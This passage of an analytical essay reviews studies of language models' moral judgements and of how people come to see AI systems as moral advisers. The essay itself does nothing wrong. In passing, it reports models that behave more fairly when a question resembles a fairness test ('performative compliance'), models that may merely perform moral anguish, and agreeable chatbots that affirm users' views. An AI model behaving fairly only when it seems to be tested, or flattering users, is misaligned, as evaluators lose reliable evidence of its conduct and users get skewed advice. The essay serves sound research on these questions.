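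### Changes that should alter the answer

A competent judge changes her answer when the morally important facts change. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, tested whether language models do this, using 30 short scenarios from earlier psychological research. They reworded each one so that the text stayed nearly the same but the meaning changed, sometimes by altering a single letter. In one scenario, a man cuts off an elder's beard to shame him, and the reworded version changes "shame" to "shave".

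The researchers asked 374 Americans to rate either the original or the reworded scenarios from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical). They gave the same scenarios ten times each to GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1 70b and CENTAUR, a version of the Llama model trained further on about 10 million human responses from psychological experiments.

All four models' ratings correlated almost perfectly with people's on the original scenarios (0.97 to 0.99), but the correlations fell to between 0.46 and 0.64 on the reworded ones. When the wording changed, people's ratings moved by an average of 2.20 points, compared with 0.42 for GPT-4o-mini and 1.25 for CENTAUR, which moved the most of the four models.

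| What the person does | People | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Cuts off an elder's beard to shame him | −2.94 | −3.90 |
| Cuts off an elder's beard to shave him | 0.48 | −3.82 |
| Campaigns to release wrongfully convicted prisoners | 2.60 | 3.86 |
| Campaigns to release rightfully convicted prisoners | −1.35 | 3.81 |
| Takes a shortcut in a marathon to win | −2.51 | −3.80 |
| Runs on the course in a marathon to win | 1.22 | −3.90 |

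Probably no moral theory condemns running a marathon on the course. GPT-4o-mini apparently recognised a familiar story about cheating and gave the usual verdict, which is good evidence of a facsimile. It also shows why consistency isn't enough, because the model's ratings of the original and reworded scenarios had a correlation of 0.99 when it should have distinguished between them.

People also gave an average rating of 1.76, on the ethical side of the scale, to a reworded scenario in which someone helps a man in a wheelchair *into* a busy intersection instead of across it. Many of them probably missed the change or assumed that he wanted to go there. The difference between people and models was also less clear for Llama and CENTAUR. After the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons, the correlation between these models' original and reworded ratings was not significantly higher than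 people's, although a further analysis found that the rewording affected the models differently from people.

Schröder and colleagues conclude that models generalise by similarity of text, not of meaning, and that nobody should expect them to respond to new situations as people do. This conclusion is too strong, because the study tested only four models, all since superseded, and none of them worked through the scenarios at length before giving a rating. The study does show that a model can agree almost perfectly with people on published cases and still fail to notice what makes those cases right or wrong.

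### Changes that should not alter the answer

Models can also change their answers for no good reason. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared models from the GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude 3 families with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas. The models were more altruistic than people when self-interest conflicted with the common good. They also endorsed doing nothing more often than people did when a better overall outcome conflicted with a moral rule.

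In a second study, Cheung and colleagues changed the wording of the question without changing the choice. Suppose a user's father is on a ventilator. "Should I keep him on it?" and "Should I take him off it?" are about the same decision, so a consistent adviser who answers "no" to one must answer "yes" to the other. The researchers found that the models, except GPT-4o, tended to answer "no" to both. People did not have this bias. Further comparisons suggested that the models' bias came from post-training.

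A preference for inaction may be a real moral position. Many philosophers think that causing harm is worse than allowing it, and a model that favoured inaction under both wordings would have a disposition of that kind. The bias towards "no", however, can't be a moral position, because it leads to opposite advice about the same father. It counts directly against a settled disposition on these dilemmas, and also against competence, since the choice of verb is not a moral reason.

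Even smaller changes can affect the results. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* reports that relabelling two options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" can change which one a model prefers. Haas and colleagues cite a case in which models gave opposite answers to the same questions when the format changed from multiple choice to short open-ended replies.

Shafiei, Li and Tsvetkov (2026), in *Moral Safety in LLMs*, kept the dilemma and a person's demographic identity the same but varied how the model learned of that identity. For instance, the model might read that a job candidate is Muslim, or only that she fasts during Ramadan. When the models had to infer the identity, the rate of harmful decisions rose by 4.4 percentage points, even when they inferred it correctly. The researchers call this performative compliance, because the models were fairest when the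 question looked most like a test of fairness. The effect is modest, and people may also be fairer when a label reminds them to be, but someone who is fair only when reminded has a weak disposition to be fair.

*A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) reports a more favourable result and introduces MORPH-1K, a set of 1,000 cases. The researchers asked eight models to list the morally relevant features of each case, then made three kinds of irrelevant change to the cases. The models often listed a different number of features afterwards, but the similarity of the lists' content stayed above the researchers' threshold.

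This is compatible with the findings of Cheung and colleagues, because a model could pick out the same facts every time and still give a different yes-or-no answer when the wording changes. MORPH-1K tests what a model picks out, while the ventilator question tests what it recommends. MORPH-1K's creators acknowledge that such tests are better at detecting unreliability than at certifying competence. For example, a system that ignored the case and always listed "honesty, harm and fairness" would be perfectly stable without showing competence.

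### Steady answers to hard choices

Models may be too consistent on questions where reasonable people disagree. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, presented at a conference in June 2026, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) asked models which of two patients should receive a kidney when the patients differed in age, drinking habits and number of dependents. Each model made the same 14 choices 60 times, and the researchers compared the results with an earlier study of people making the same choices. The models included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash and 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3 and R1, Llama 3.3 and Gemma 3.

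Like most people, the models generally chose younger patients and lighter drinkers. Their choices were less predictable when patients had different numbers of dependents. Claude 3.5 Haiku chose patients with fewer dependents, the opposite of what most people chose. Hosseini says in the Penn State news article *Who gets the kidney?* (Fetzer, 2026) that the models fixate on a single factor instead of balancing several.

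People chose against the majority's preferred patient in 17.3% of their responses. For the models in the paper's comparison, the figure ranged from 0.2% for Llama 3.3 to 6.2% for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Dickerson and colleagues regard this as a failure to represent moral disagreement. That is a fair concern if a hospital wants software to reflect public opinion. But the paper compares many people with many runs of each model. One person might be just as consistent if she could face the same choice 60 times without remembering her earlier answers.

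A further experiment avoids this problem by letting respondents choose to flip a coin. People sometimes chose this option, but the models rarely did. Training the models on a small set of human decisions made them express more indecision, but not always in the cases where people were undecided. It would in any case be odd to count this as a gain in competence, since a model can learn how often to say "flip a coin" without recognising that two patients have equally strong claims.

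These results are evidence of settled dispositions, at least about ages and drinks in simple descriptions. The Ash Center's *AI models appear to recognize moral complexity — then ignore it* describes more evidence from a study called "Crocodile Tears", which gave versions of Claude, GPT, Llama and DeepSeek tragic trade-offs, where either option meant a serious moral loss. In nearly 87% of the trials, all four models chose the same option, usually the one that protected workers' safety, while reporting that the choice was difficult. People who are truly undecided, by contrast, choose roughly at random.

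The researchers suspect that the models only perform moral anguish. The models' reports of difficulty are weak evidence that they found anything difficult, but the consistency of their choices does not show that the reports are false. A judge may agonise over every case in which a parent of young children faces prison and still choose prison each time.

Yuan and colleagues (2024) studied a conflict much like the one in the brother's request. The team tested 20 models on 1,730 dilemmas in which both options were defensible, according to MINT's *Language Model Moral Competence*, an overview of research from the laboratory that produced Snoswell and colleagues' survey. The models chose truth over loyalty 93.5% of the time. But even the best models gave consistent answers in only 60% to 80% of cases when the same dilemma was presented in a different form. So a model from that period would probably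 have told the user not to lie, but it might have changed its answer if he had described the situation differently.

### Marking the reasoning

A verdict reveals little about the reasons for it, so some researchers grade the reasoning instead. *MOREBENCH* (2025) does this with 1,000 moral scenarios. In some, a person asks for advice, and in others an AI has to act for itself. Fifty-three experts in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for what good reasoning about these scenarios should include or avoid, each weighted from −3 (critically detrimental) to +3 (critically important).

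Suppose reasoning about the brother's request were scored on four criteria: it considers the wife's interest in the truth (+3), notes that the user doesn't know why the brother needs an alibi (+2), suggests what to say to him (+1), and does not help fabricate evidence (−3 if it does). The weights add up to 9, ignoring their signs. Reasoning that met every criterion except the second would score roughly (3 + 1 + 3)/9, or 78%.

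MINT reports that models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1, met an average of 41.5% of the criteria for logically integrating moral considerations, compared with 77.5% of those for avoiding harm. Larger models were not reliably better, and scores on mathematics and science benchmarks did not predict scores on this one. The models also reasoned better within Jeremy Bentham's utilitarianism and Kant's ethics of duty than within other moral theories.

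These results suggest that models had learned to avoid offensive answers without learning to connect their reasons. But it is unclear how well people would do. To check the benchmark, the researchers had experts write essays of about 500 words on 30 of the scenarios, and even the high-quality essays averaged only 0.53 to 0.55 out of 1. So an imperfect score doesn't necessarily mean poor reasoning. The AI judge that decided whether each response met each criterion also sometimes disagreed with human experts, scoring about 76 out of 100 for agreement in its worst category.

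Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, reanalysed the benchmark and reached a conclusion much more favourable to the models. They object mainly that the philosophers listed everything a response might consider, while the models wrote ordinary answers, which sensible writers wouldn't make so exhaustive. They therefore gave models the philosophers' task of writing criteria. On a sample of 100 scenarios, criteria written by Claude Opus 4.6 captured 89.0% of the content of the human criteria, compared with 70.9% for its ordinary answers. Criteria written by GPT-5.4 captured 88.0%, and those by Gemini 2.5 Pro captured 83.6%.

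They also argue that many of the human criteria break the benchmark's own rule that a criterion should reflect what most good responses would include. GPT-5.4 identified such criteria and proposed more general wording, and Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed the changes. They rewrote 44% of the criteria, and the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

Comparing like with like is an improvement. It shows that a model can leave out of an answer a consideration it is able to identify, much as Chomsky's tired speaker still knows the grammar. The rise after rewriting the criteria is less impressive, because general criteria are easier to meet. "Considers the effect on the wife" is easier than "notices that she may make decisions about money or children on the basis of the lie". Zhu and Lazar think the narrower kind unfairly penalises reasonable answers. A critic could reply that moral skill consists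 of noticing such particulars.

The results for small models make this worry more serious. Criteria written by Llama 3.1 8B, a model small enough to run on a laptop, captured 86.2% of the human content, more than Gemini 2.5 Pro's did. Its ordinary answers scored only 53.5%. Either knowing what matters morally is easy for language models, or a long enough list of general considerations will match most of what a philosopher writes. The models listed more than twice as many considerations of their own as the philosophers did, but many of the extra ones concerned presentation, such as framing the dilemma fairly. The two sides were about equal on harms and benefits.

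Zhu and Lazar accept that a model that does well on such tasks could still fail in messier situations where nobody has picked out the relevant facts. Lazar had already helped to test this in *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025), which divided moral competence into five tasks: finding the morally relevant features of a situation, weighing them, explaining why they matter, reaching an overall judgement and recognising what further information would help. Human assessors compared pairs of answers for each task, without a list of correct answers.

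The researchers tested six models that are now old: Llama 3.3, GPT-4o, OpenAI's o1, DeepSeek V3, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In the first experiment, the models and members of the public responded to 12 published dilemmas, and 590 assessors rated every model as at least as good as the people on all five tasks. For the second experiment, the researchers used 12 new stories, removing morally loaded words and adding irrelevant details. This time, 586 assessors rated three of the models below people at finding the relevant features.

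Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed the most. Its score relative to people on this task fell from +0.14 to −0.35, so its chance of winning a comparison with a human answer fell from about 53% to about 41%. The researchers calculated the scores from the assessors' choices, using essentially the same formula that developers use for preference models. Gemini and DeepSeek also did worse. GPT-4o, o1 and Llama were about level with people, and none of the six models did significantly worse at explaining why the features mattered or at reaching a judgement.

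This is the best evidence here that published dilemmas make a model's task easier by showing what matters, as in "Emma must decide whether to betray her friend." The size of the effect is uncertain, however, because the researchers compared the best of several human answers to each dilemma with each model's first answer, which gave the people an advantage.

The second experiment also included professional moral philosophers, and assessors rated them no higher than the public on any of the five tasks. Perhaps philosophers are no better at everyday moral problems. Or perhaps the assessors could not recognise better reasoning, in which case the experiment measured perceived competence more than actual competence.

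### Consistency, competence and commitment

A future model that passed all of these tests on cases it had never seen would have settled dispositions on the subjects tested. It would be reasonable to call the model morally competent in Haas and colleagues' sense, but it still might not be committed to any of its answers.

The word "commitment" causes some confusion in this literature. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) describes the facsimile problem as the possibility that a model imitates moral reasoning while lacking "stable underlying commitments". Tests can detect stability, but stability alone would not satisfy Keshet, who requires the system to own its acts, or Fenoglio, who requires that other people can hold it to what it says. In most of these experiments, researchers record the model's answer, and then nothing happens to the model, whether the answer was good or bad.

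A tester could come back a week later and tell the model that its advice had ruined a marriage. A model with a record of the first conversation might defend the advice or apologise for it, as a friend would. That would be a better test than asking about the ventilator twice, but the training data also contains people's defences and apologies, so the model's response could still be a facsimile.

Inconsistency does not prove that a commitment is absent either. MINT describes a 2024 study by Nunes and colleagues that compared the abstract values people and models endorsed with their judgements of particular cases. The values explained only 1% to 10% of the variation in judgements for GPT-4 and Claude 2.1, compared with 17% to 38% for people. Most of the variation in people's judgements was therefore also unexplained, yet nobody would conclude that people have no moral commitments.

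## What leads users to see a system as moral

Users judge whether a system is moral from a conversation or two, and partly from what they already believe about AI. Someone who asks a chatbot about a brother's alibi decides whether it seems wise without first asking the question in fifty different wordings. Psychologists have measured these impressions, and their results can look contradictory. People rate a machine's moral answers above human ones, yet agree less with answers they think a machine wrote. The results differ partly because the participants were judging different things.

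### Four kinds of judgement

The simplest judgement is about the answer itself. A reader can think "don't lie to her" is sound advice without any opinion about what produced it. A judgement of moral character goes further and credits the adviser with being honest, kind or well-meaning. A judgement of moral competence concerns skills such as knowing the norms, foreseeing who will be hurt and explaining why that matters. Attributing moral agency means thinking that the adviser can itself do wrong and deserve blame for it. A user might find the advice excellent and the chatbot well informed, and still think the chatbot doesn't deserve blame for a bad outcome.

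In 2019, the communication researcher Jaime Banks published the perceived moral agency scale, a widely used questionnaire with two parts. The morality part covers matters such as whether the machine has a sense of right and wrong. The dependency part covers whether it can do only what its programming or its owners dictate, and a machine that seems less dependent scores higher on agency. Someone who thought a chatbot knew right from wrong but merely followed its programming would rate it high on morality and low on agency. The single question "How moral is it?" would not capture that difference. The morality part combines knowing what is right with being inclined to do it, which other researchers measure separately.

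"Agency" has another meaning in this field. In 2007, the psychologists Heather Gray, Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner found that people judge a mind partly by how well it can make plans and carry them out, which the researchers called agency, and partly by how much it can feel, which they called experience. A chess program plans well but does only what its programming makes it do, so it could score high on agency in their sense and low in Banks's.

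### Blind comparisons of human and machine answers

*Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, by Eyal Aharoni and colleagues, reported the first experiment to give a language model the Moral Turing Test. The experiment is now mostly of historical interest because it used an early version of GPT-4. The researchers asked 68 philosophy students to explain why ten acts were or were not wrong, then paired the best answer about each act with one from GPT-4. A sample of 286 Americans, who did not know that a computer had written any of the answers, compared each pair on ten questions, such as which responder was more virtuous.

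Participants preferred GPT-4's answers to human ones on almost every measure, including virtue, intelligence and trustworthiness. The researchers then revealed that one answer in each pair came from a computer and asked which. Participants were right in about 80% of cases, according to PsyPost's *AI-generated moral advice seen as superior to human answers, study finds*, although the researchers had predicted they would do no better than chance. The researchers suggest that participants may have recognized GPT-4's answers by their quality.

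One pair of answers concerned a man who robs a passer-by at gunpoint to pay for drugs. The student wrote that the robber had hurt an innocent, hard-working person to feed his addiction. GPT-4 wrote of the victim's "right to safety and personal autonomy" and of a cycle of addiction and harm. The two answers reach the same verdict for overlapping reasons, but GPT-4's sounds more like a textbook. A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (2025), attributes the high ratings to this kind of difference in style.

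People can reasonably prefer a well-written answer, since they can't use advice they don't understand, but it would be wrong to infer from good prose that the writer is a better person. Both writers condemned an armed robbery, which is almost no evidence of virtue. In the question about virtue, participants were asked to judge character from a paragraph that contained little evidence of it, though they could answer "no preference".

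Students in an introductory philosophy course are also a low standard for comparison. In 2025, Danica Dillion and colleagues compared advice from GPT-4o with that of the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who answers readers' moral questions in the *New York Times* column "The Ethicist". Americans rated GPT-4o's advice slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than his. Appiah writes for a newspaper audience as well as for the person who asked, and some readers may prefer advice that sticks to the question.

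The title of that paper rightly refers to "perceived moral expertise". The public may not be able to recognise expertise in ethics, since Kilov and colleagues' assessors rated professional moral philosophers no higher than laypeople. A slight preference for a chatbot over a philosopher shows that many people would be content with the chatbot's advice, but it may not show that the chatbot reasons better.

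### Disagreeing with answers that seem machine-made

In these comparisons, people rated the answers before they had any reason to think about AI. *A moral Turing test* (Garcia, Qian and Palminteri, 2026), a study by researchers in Geneva and Paris and at Google DeepMind, asked participants about an answer's source and whether they agreed with it together. For each of 60 scenarios from earlier psychological research, the researchers collected 30 answers from people and 30 from each of two GPT-3.5 models. Each answer was a yes or no with a short justification. Some scenarios had no moral content, such as whether to wait for a promotion before buying a computer. The moral ones were either impersonal, like diverting a runaway trolley towards one person to save five, or personal, like pushing someone off a bridge to stop the trolley.

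The researchers showed each of 230 new participants about 45 of these answers and paid a small bonus for every correct guess about whether a human or an AI had written them. Participants guessed correctly 64% of the time when the AI answers came from the older model and 71% of the time when they came from the newer one. The newer model was easier to identify partly because its answers were so thorough and tended to repeat the question. For example, when asked whether to leave an injured man at the roadside to protect a car's leather seats, it explained at length why a human life matters more than the seats.

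People tended to think a machine had written an answer if it was long and contained no typing errors or the word "I". Garcia and colleagues had a GPT-3.5 model shorten the older model's answers and add occasional spelling mistakes. This made the AI harder to detect, though participants still did better than chance. The rewritten answers contained no more mistakes than the human ones, but people kept treating mistakes as a sign of a human author.

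The results for agreement depend on whether one sorts the answers by their real source or by the source that participants guessed.

| Type of scenario | Sorted by real source | Sorted by guessed source |
|---|---|---|
| No moral content | People agreed more with human answers | People agreed more with answers they thought were human |
| Impersonal dilemma | No clear difference | The same, but more weakly |
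| Personal dilemma | People agreed more with AI answers | People agreed more with answers they thought were human |

Garcia and colleagues conclude that people like AI's answers to the hardest dilemmas but don't give AI credit for them. They attribute this to people favouring their own group, a bias psychologists can produce by sorting people into groups on almost any basis.

Both halves of that conclusion may have a simpler explanation. The preference for AI in personal dilemmas was clear only for the newer model, which refused to do the personal harm more consistently than the human respondents did. The agreement measure combined agreement with the verdict and with the justification, so a participant who thinks it is wrong to push someone off a bridge would agree with the newer model more often, even if its reasoning was no better.

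The apparent bias against AI may also arise because people who dislike an answer conclude that a machine wrote it, especially if the answer weighs lives against each other, as people expect machines to do. This is possible because participants guessed the labels "human" and "AI", which the study did not assign at random. In the study's analysis of wording, terms such as "lives" and "save" predicted disagreement. Among the rewritten answers, similar terms also led people to guess that an AI was the author. Yet neither GPT-3.5 model favoured sacrificing one person for several more often than people did.

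An experimenter can avoid this problem by telling participants the source. Garcia and colleagues cite earlier research on advertising and similar writing in which people preferred the AI's work to human work when they didn't know who wrote it. Revealing the source narrowed the gap without lowering people's opinion of the AI's work, which suggests that they give extra credit to human authors and don't penalise machines.

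Even if real, a bias of this kind would sometimes be reasonable, because some advice rests on the adviser's experience. "I covered for my brother once and regretted it for years" is a reason to listen to a person, but it is false when a chatbot says it. Other advice gives reasons that are equally good from a machine or a friend, such as that lying to the wife would deprive her of information she needs. Rejecting that advice because of its source is a mistake. The justifications in this study were mostly of the second kind, so their authorship should have made little difference.

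Garcia and colleagues collected their data in early 2024 using models that were already old. They did not preregister the study (publish their hypotheses and methods in advance). They say researchers should retest the detection rates with newer models.

### From intelligence to morality

A description of what a system can do can also lead people to see it as moral. Myers and Everett tested this in nine preregistered experiments with nearly 4,000 participants, mainly British. In the main experiments, participants read about either a human called Tom or an AI called OmegaAI. In one of these, some participants read that experts had rated the agent's intelligence extremely high, while others read that experts had rated it very low. Participants expected the highly intelligent agent to be more moral. The description of intelligence explained about 11% of the variation in their ratings that remained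 after accounting for other factors.

In other experiments, the same people rated the agent before and after its intelligence rose from very low to superhuman. Tom became more intelligent by taking a pill, and OmegaAI through an advance in machine learning. The story contained no indication that either had become kinder.

"More moral" could just mean better informed about morals, so the later experiments separated moral competence from moral motivation. The competence questions covered whether the agent understood moral norms, could predict good and bad outcomes, and could justify its actions. The motivation questions covered whether it was concerned about avoiding harm, wanted to help others, and cared about fairness. These experiments also defined intelligence narrowly, as the ability to achieve one's goals, whatever they are.

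| How participants gave their ratings | What they rated | Rise for the AI | Rise for Tom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before and after a gain in general intelligence | Morality overall | 1.11 points | 0.22 points |
| Before and after a gain in the ability to achieve goals | Moral competence | 2.51 points | 2.41 points |
| The same | Moral motivation | 1.75 points | 0.84 points |
| As a direct estimate of the change caused by that gain | Moral competence | 1.25 standard deviations | 1.25 standard deviations |
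| The same | Moral motivation | 0.92 standard deviations | 0.89 standard deviations |

The scale runs from 1 to 7, so these changes are large, except for the one in Tom's overall morality. People expected both competence and motivation to improve, with competence improving more.

The link was stronger for AI, which Myers and Everett find remarkable because humans depend on cooperation and so have more reason to become moral as they become clever. But the difference appeared only in the before-and-after experiments. When separate groups read about either a clever agent or a dull one, with no breakthrough, intelligence raised expected moral motivation about as much for Tom as for the AI, and raised expected competence slightly more for Tom.

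The pill may be part of the explanation. Earlier research cited by Myers and Everett found that people regard humans with artificially boosted intelligence as less moral, so participants may have been wary of Tom after he took it. But Tom also took the pill when participants estimated the change directly, and there their estimates for him and the AI were similar. The safest conclusion is that people infer morality from intelligence in both cases, and that the evidence for a special effect of AI is mixed.

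Myers and Everett think a halo effect, in which one good quality makes people assume others, can't be the whole explanation. One of their reasons is that making the agent more moral raised its perceived intelligence by more than making it more intelligent raised its perceived morality. That was true of Tom (0.55 points against 0.22), but for the AI the two effects were about equal (0.99 and 1.11 points), which is roughly what a halo would produce. Their better evidence is that participants distinguished competence from motivation, since an indiscriminate halo should have raised both equally.

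Users can reasonably infer moral competence from intelligence. An agent that gets better at achieving its goals will usually get better at predicting how its actions affect people, and learning the local norms helps with most goals. Intelligence is much weaker evidence of moral motivation. Suppose OmegaAI's goal is to sell unnecessary insurance to pensioners. If it becomes superhumanly good at this, it will sell more insurance, but the improvement would not make it care more about pensioners. This example applies the orthogonality thesis, but one can accept the example without accepting the thesis in general.

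The participants' inference is partly defensible, because the most capable models tend to come from companies that also spend heavily on safety training. Someone who hears that a real model is very capable therefore has some reason to expect it to behave well. But in the story about OmegaAI, only the system's intelligence changed, so this reasoning does not apply. Myers and Everett also warn that if people credit good behaviour to intelligence alone, they may stop demanding the safety work that produces it.

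Some participants may also have read "concerned with avoiding harm" as a description of behavior, as when people say that a cautious driving program worries about cyclists. They would then have been predicting that the AI would consistently tend to avoid harm, without attributing any real concern to it. That prediction would still need evidence about the AI's goals, which the story did not provide.

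### Liveliness, friendliness and looks

People who use chatbots can judge them by more than reported intelligence. In *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors*, Liew, Tan and colleagues (2026) surveyed 758 people in Malaysia. Nearly all were students, and 94% were between 18 and 23 years old. Respondents imagined asking systems such as ChatGPT or Claude about dilemmas over relationships, religion, abortion and similar matters. They then rated them on human-likeness, liveliness, likeability and intelligence, and answered questions adapted from Banks's scale about the chatbots' agency and morality.

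People who rated chatbots as more human-like or lively also tended to rate them higher on agency, meaning they saw them as acting more independently. Neither trait had a separate connection with morality, but people who rated chatbots higher on agency tended to see them as more moral. Each standard deviation of liveliness went with about 0.33 standard deviations more agency, and each standard deviation of agency went with 0.28 standard deviations more morality. Multiplying the two gives an indirect effect of liveliness on morality of about 0.09 standard deviations, which is very small.

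Likeability and intelligence, by contrast, were associated with higher ratings for morality (by 0.21 and 0.20 standard deviations) but not for agency. Respondents could therefore regard a chatbot as a good moral adviser because it was pleasant and clever, without thinking it had a will of its own. The result for intelligence fits what Myers and Everett found.

This evidence is weaker than an experiment because everyone answered all the questions in one sitting and the researchers did not vary the chatbots. A student who likes ChatGPT may rate it generously on everything. The survey is also better evidence about likeability than about human-likeness. The questions about human-likeness and liveliness overlapped so much that respondents may hardly have distinguished them, and the researchers had to drop the question most directly about communicating "in a humanlike manner".

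In 2021 research on robots, the psychologist Michael Laakasuo and colleagues asked people to evaluate the same moral choices made by a human and by robots that varied in appearance. People judged a choice less moral when an eerily human-looking robot made it than when a human or a plainly mechanical robot did. The researchers called this the moral uncanny valley, after the discomfort people feel at figures that look almost human. According to Liew and colleagues, creepiness seems to lower moral evaluations without much affecting perceived agency, which mirrors their own finding for likeability. Making a machine more human-like can therefore make it seem less moral if people find the result unsettling.

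A robot's face has no bearing on whether its choice was right, so this effect is an error. Friendliness is harder to dismiss because in people it is at least weak evidence of good intentions, although con artists can be charming too. But a company can give a chatbot a warm tone for commercial reasons, in which case the tone is mainly evidence of what the company thinks customers like. Friendliness may even be a reason to doubt the advice, because Liew and colleagues point out that agreeable systems tend to affirm what users already believe. For example, a user who wants permission to lie for his brother may find a chatbot more likeable if it grants it.

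### Why a self-driving car scored as high as a chimpanzee

None of this shows that people think machines can do wrong. Ladak, Wilks and colleagues (2025) asked 975 Americans about this directly in *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*. The study covered 14 AI systems and 12 other entities, including a rock, an ant, a corporation and an adult human. Each participant saw a picture and a two-sentence description of each of 13 entities and rated them from 0 to 100 on four qualities.

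| Quality | Sample question | Lowest-rated AI | Highest-rated AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental agency | Can it make plans and work towards goals? | Jennie, a robot puppy (22) | Cicero, which plays the board game Diplomacy (39) |
| Experience | Can it feel pain? | Roomba, a vacuum cleaner (5) | Jennie (17) |
| Moral agency | Would it deserve to be held morally responsible for a bad outcome? | Roomba (23) | Tesla's Full Self-Driving car (55) |
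| Moral patiency | Would it be morally wrong to harm it? | Roomba (18) | Jennie (36) |

AI systems generally scored higher on moral agency than on mental agency. The car's moral agency score was statistically indistinguishable from a chimpanzee's. The mental health chatbot Wysa, the companion chatbot Replika and the humanoid robot Sophia scored next highest among the AI systems. ChatGPT's score was statistically indistinguishable from a cat's. An adult human scored 94, and a corporation also scored far above every AI. People rated Cicero the best planner of the AI systems, but on moral agency it scored higher than only Roomba and AlphaZero, another game-playing program.

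It is odd to give something more capacity for wrongdoing than for planning, since a being that can't plan or control itself seems a poor candidate for blame. Ladak and colleagues tested how far perceptions of mind predicted moral agency among the AI systems, and the result was roughly

moral agency = 31.5 + 0.28 × mental agency + 0.26 × experience.

An AI rated 40 for mental agency and 10 for experience would have a predicted moral agency of about 45, and one rated zero for both would still have a predicted moral agency of 31.5. The two perceptions together accounted for only 11% of the variation in moral agency ratings, so most of that variation had little to do with the mind people perceived in the machine.

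The danger a system poses is more likely to influence whether users see it as moral. A car can kill someone and a mental health chatbot can give disastrous advice, but a program that plays board games can hardly hurt anyone. Ladak and colleagues also suggest that people look for something to hold responsible when fault is unclear, and scrutinise machines more closely when they dislike the idea of them making moral decisions.

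The questions may also have contributed. One of the two questions about moral agency asked how morally wrong it would be for the entity to harm a person. Someone could rate the car highly because it would be terrible if it ran somebody over, while thinking that Tesla would be at fault. Ladak and colleagues acknowledge that their questions can't fully separate the AI from its developers, owners and operators, although a further analysis suggested that this was unlikely to explain their findings. A participant who thought that a car could literally be guilty would be mistaken on almost any of the philosophical accounts, but a high rating doesn't show that anyone thought this.

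### Bryson and Kime on identifying with machines

In *Just an Artifact* (2011), Joanna Bryson and Philip Kime offered a general explanation of why people see machines as moral agents. They argued that ethical systems depend on whom we identify with. People have long distinguished themselves from other animals by their language and reasoning, and our cultures have not yet adjusted to machines that have both. We therefore identify too closely with machines and too little with animals, whose bodies and feelings are much more like ours. They thought this also explained exaggerated hopes and fears about AI, such as the fear that robots will share the human ambition to conquer the world.

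The explanation fits Myers and Everett's results quite well. If reasoning is what makes us human, a machine that reasons better may seem to have more of our other qualities, including concern for others. The explanation also fits an experiment that Ladak and colleagues describe, in which people rated ChatGPT higher on both agency and experience after seeing its replies to three short prompts.

Other results don't fit well with Bryson and Kime's explanation that people identify with machines that talk. Ladak and colleagues' participants thought ChatGPT was about as capable of feeling as a rock, and they rated every AI well below an ant on moral patiency. People who identified strongly with talking machines would be unlikely to rate them below an insect. The highest score for moral agency went to a car, which doesn't hold conversations. Garcia and colleagues offer almost the opposite explanation,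 that people see AI as a group of outsiders and discount its opinions.

Perhaps people identify with a machine's reasoning but not with the machine as a whole. That would explain why they are more willing to hold it responsible than to protect it. Identifying only with the reasoning would be a less serious mistake than the one Bryson and Kime described, but still a mistake if it led people to excuse the company that built the car.

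The people who gave these ratings had read two sentences about each system and barely knew many of the systems. People who talk to Replika every evening may see it differently. Ladak and colleagues' participants who were more familiar with AI rated the AI systems slightly higher on moral patiency. Either familiarity increases people's concern for these systems, or people already inclined to care about them seek them out.

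## How perceived morality affects trust, advice and blame

Someone who thinks a chatbot is wise may say they trust it, change their mind because of its advice, or act on the advice. These don't always go together, and people often follow moral advice from systems they claim not to trust. Most of the research covers what people say about chatbots or how they judge imaginary cases, and much less covers what they do.

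### Advice that moved people more than they realised

In December 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT's release, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl began one of the first experiments on moral advice from a chatbot, reported in *ChatGPT’s inconsistent moral advice influences users’ judgment* (2023). They asked ChatGPT several times, in different words, whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. Its answers included arguments both for and against the sacrifice. They then had 1,851 people in the United States each read one of these answers before judging a trolley dilemma. Some believed the answer came from ChatGPT, and others believed it came from a human moral adviser.

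The advice influenced people's judgements both about diverting the trolley and about pushing a man off a bridge to stop it. In the bridge case, it changed which view the majority held. Knowing that the adviser was a chatbot made almost no difference.

Afterwards, 80% of participants said they would have made the same judgement without advice. Many of them must have been wrong. The researchers assigned the advice at random, so without it the groups would have given about the same answers. But the answers participants thought they would have given differed between the groups almost as much as their actual answers did.

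Krügel and colleagues analysed only the 767 people who could correctly identify both the adviser and the advice. These people had probably read more carefully than the rest, so the effect on a typical reader may be smaller. In *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas*, Ikeda (2024) studied 1,925 people and also found that ChatGPT's advice had about as much influence as an expert's, although some decisions were harder to influence, particularly those based on negative emotions.

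Inconsistency has become less of a problem in simple tests. In *A FASPE Perspective on LLM-Based Chatbots*, Doering and Norman reworded a set of dilemmas and found that GPT-4, GPT-4o and several other models gave the same recommendation every time, while GPT-3.5's agreement rate was 73%. But a consistent model with a mistaken view would push all its users toward that view, whereas the ChatGPT of 2022 pushed some users one way and some the other.

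### Whether people want moral advice from AI

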